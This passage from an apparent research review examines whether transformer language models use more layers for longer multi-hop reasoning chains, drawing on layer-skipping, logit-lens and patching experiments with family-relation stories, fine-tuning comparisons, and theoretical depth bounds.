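The boundary changes little with difficulty in every row, but it moves by about a quarter of the network depending on the measure used. Versions trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more layers per token either, so their better reasoning probably comes from writing more tokens.

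Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model, the second measure put the boundary at layer 20 for common sense, layer 24 for competition math and layer 1 for grade-school math. The layer 1 result can't reflect a real change in how the model works, and such a noisy measure could easily miss a shift of two or three layers.

### Could these tests miss a late second hop?

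Late layers can perform the second hop even if they only refine the current prediction, provided that hop happens at the last token.

Suppose a 32-layer model finds Texas at "Dallas" in layer 9, copies it to "is" by layer 16, and looks up Austin there in layer 20. That lookup affects only the current prediction. Once the model has written "Austin", it can use the word itself when processing later tokens, so skipping layer 20 at "is" might not affect them. The depth score also leaves out the first word of the answer, because the researchers chose the dividing points between earlier and later tokens from within the answer.

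Yao and colleagues trained a four-hop model from scratch, then patched in vectors from questions that differed in only one of the people along the chain. The first person mattered most in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the others followed in deeper layers. Patching had an effect only at the last token before the answer, so a score based only on later tokens would miss the entire chain.

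The first layer-skipping test, which includes the current token, is harder to reconcile with long chains. If Llama performed both the second and third hops in the second half of its layers, skipping the layer that performs the second hop should change what the layer that performs the third hop adds. Late layers depend only weakly on each other, which suggests that Llama rarely performs both hops there on the problems tested. The result is still compatible with a two-hop chain that starts in the first half, because skipping layers there did affect later ones.

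The test may also underestimate dependence because it measures the change in a layer's whole contribution. In Claude, a small part of the vector carried most of the effect of an intermediate concept, so replacing Texas with Florida could change the answer without changing the layer's contribution much. Running the layer-skipping test on questions where swapping the intermediate concept changes the answer would show whether the test can detect this kind of dependence.

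The factual experiments on Llama and Pythia partly support a change near the middle layers. The answer was readable by about that point, and later layers raised it to first place. This suggests that the second hop often starts around the middle and that much of the later processing refines the answer.

### Family stories with one-word answers

Curth and colleagues used problems with single-token answers to avoid averaging over long answers. Each problem is a story that gives a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, with no distracting facts. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, the word after "Elizabeth is Michael's" should be "daughter".

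Averaging over the tokens in an answer can hide extra depth. If one token in a 50-token answer needs ten more layers than usual, the average rises by only 0.2 layers. In a one-token answer, the full ten-layer increase would be visible. The number of hops also measures the required steps more precisely than a difficulty rating does, although a model can still take shortcuts.

The researchers applied the logit lens to models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters. In all of them, words for family relations became very probable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. This shows when the model is ready to name a relation, but not when it has found the right one. The "say a capital" features in Claude similarly indicate only the kind of answer.

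In most smaller models, the correct answer began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In Llama 3.1 8B, two 7B Qwen models and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for shorter stories, so longer chains seem to need more layers in these models.

Models' greater accuracy on short stories could also explain the logit lens result. A strong signal for an answer makes it the top prediction at an earlier layer than a weak signal does, even if both signals start to grow at the same layer. Comparing short and long stories that models answer correctly and with equal confidence would help rule this out.

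The final layers also sometimes made the answer worse. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-hop stories in its middle layers but only 10% at the end, where it often output a blank line instead. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was wrong for the model.

### Longer chains start earlier

A patching experiment shows when each relation reaches the last token. The researchers changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. They then ran the altered story but restored the original vector at one token and layer. If "lead" is the original answer's logit minus the new answer's, then

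recovery = (lead after patch − lead in altered story) / (lead in original story − lead in altered story)

with negative values counted as zero. If the original answer leads by 4 in the original story, trails by 4 in the altered one and leads by 2 after the patch, recovery is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

The model moves and combines information across tokens between the layer where restoring the changed word stops working and the layer where restoring the last token starts to work.

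In longer stories, pretrained models generally used more layers for this process, mainly by starting it in earlier layers rather than continuing it into later ones. In the main version of the experiment, the information also reached the last token earlier, but this didn't happen in stories with more varied relations.

The stories in the main version originally contained only brothers and sisters, so a model could answer an altered story by noticing its one parent, uncle or aunt, without working through the whole chain. The version with more varied relations is a better test, and its results confirm the earlier start.

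Curth and colleagues also applied some of the earlier studies' broad measures to their own stories. The differences between short and long chains were small and inconsistent across pretrained models. So the studies disagree at least partly because they used different measures, not only different tasks.

### Training can make depth use more adaptive

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using either LoRA, which changed only the attention parts by adding small matrices, or full fine-tuning, which changed the whole model. With both methods, the models learned to solve new stories of the same lengths as those in training.

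The fully fine-tuned models adapted their depth more clearly. The correct answer appeared later for longer chains, especially in the larger models, and the models used many more layers to combine information. With LoRA, the answer appeared at about the same depth for every chain length. Patching showed that both kinds of model started to combine information earlier and finished later when the chain was longer.

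Full fine-tuning made GPT-2 Large much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 15.6 to over 1,000. With LoRA, it rose only to 15.7. A general-purpose model may need many of its layers for ordinary language, leaving few for a long chain.

The fully fine-tuned models also did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the LoRA models did not. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had already used all their depth on stories of the lengths seen in training. But the longer stories contain more siblings and possible shortcuts, so success on them is weak evidence of longer reasoning.

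Csordás and colleagues also found that models they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, especially when the layers shared weights, although they based this on inspecting a few examples by hand. Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems had only a marginal effect. Curth and colleagues trained smaller models at a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain why full fine-tuning changed their models so much more.

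### What theory proves about depth

Mathematical results confirm that depth can limit composition, but the limits are far from the sizes of real models. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer can't reliably compose two functions on n items if

H(d + 1)p < n log n

where H is the number of attention heads, d the embedding dimension and p the number of bits per value. With 10 heads, 100 dimensions and 16-bit values, the left side is 16,160. The right side, with the logarithm in base 2, is about 21,900 for 2,000 items, so such a layer must fail on some pairs of functions.

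Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the result to several layers. They construct a task with L successive functions that a small model with L + 1 layers can solve but one with L layers can't. "Small" is relative to the length of the prompt, n:

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here d is the dimension of each head. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even if Hdp were only 2, the theorem would apply only to prompts of at least 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) tokens. The theorem therefore establishes a difference in principle but sets no practical limit for a two-layer model.

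The bound from Yao and colleagues is closer to the factual questions. It says that for some sets of relations, a model needs at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers for k hops, assuming that its attention pattern doesn't depend on the person the question starts from. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768 and H is 12. With 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.18 million, so the formula doesn't require a second layer until the chain has more than a million hops. The layer-by-layer lookup in their four-hop model is something it learned, and this bound doesn't explain why it needed several layers.

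Depth doesn't always have to grow by a fixed amount per hop either. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) constructs a transformer that composes k steps with only log₂ k + 1 layers, if its vectors are wide enough. Eight steps take four layers and sixteen take five. Zhu and colleagues therefore generalize too far when they say in their survey that the possible number of reasoning steps grows in proportion to the number of layers.

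A model could process a family chain without using a separate layer for each relation by combining relations in pairs. For example, it could combine "father's brother" into "uncle" before identifying whose father is meant. Eight relations would become four, then two, then one, so doubling the length of the chain would add only one round. Such a model would compose the relations but use only a few more layers for longer chains.

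These results don't show which method a trained model uses. A lower bound covers the hardest cases, and a construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Llama 2 7B, for example, has far more layers than an efficient two-step lookup should need, yet it still fails many two-hop questions.
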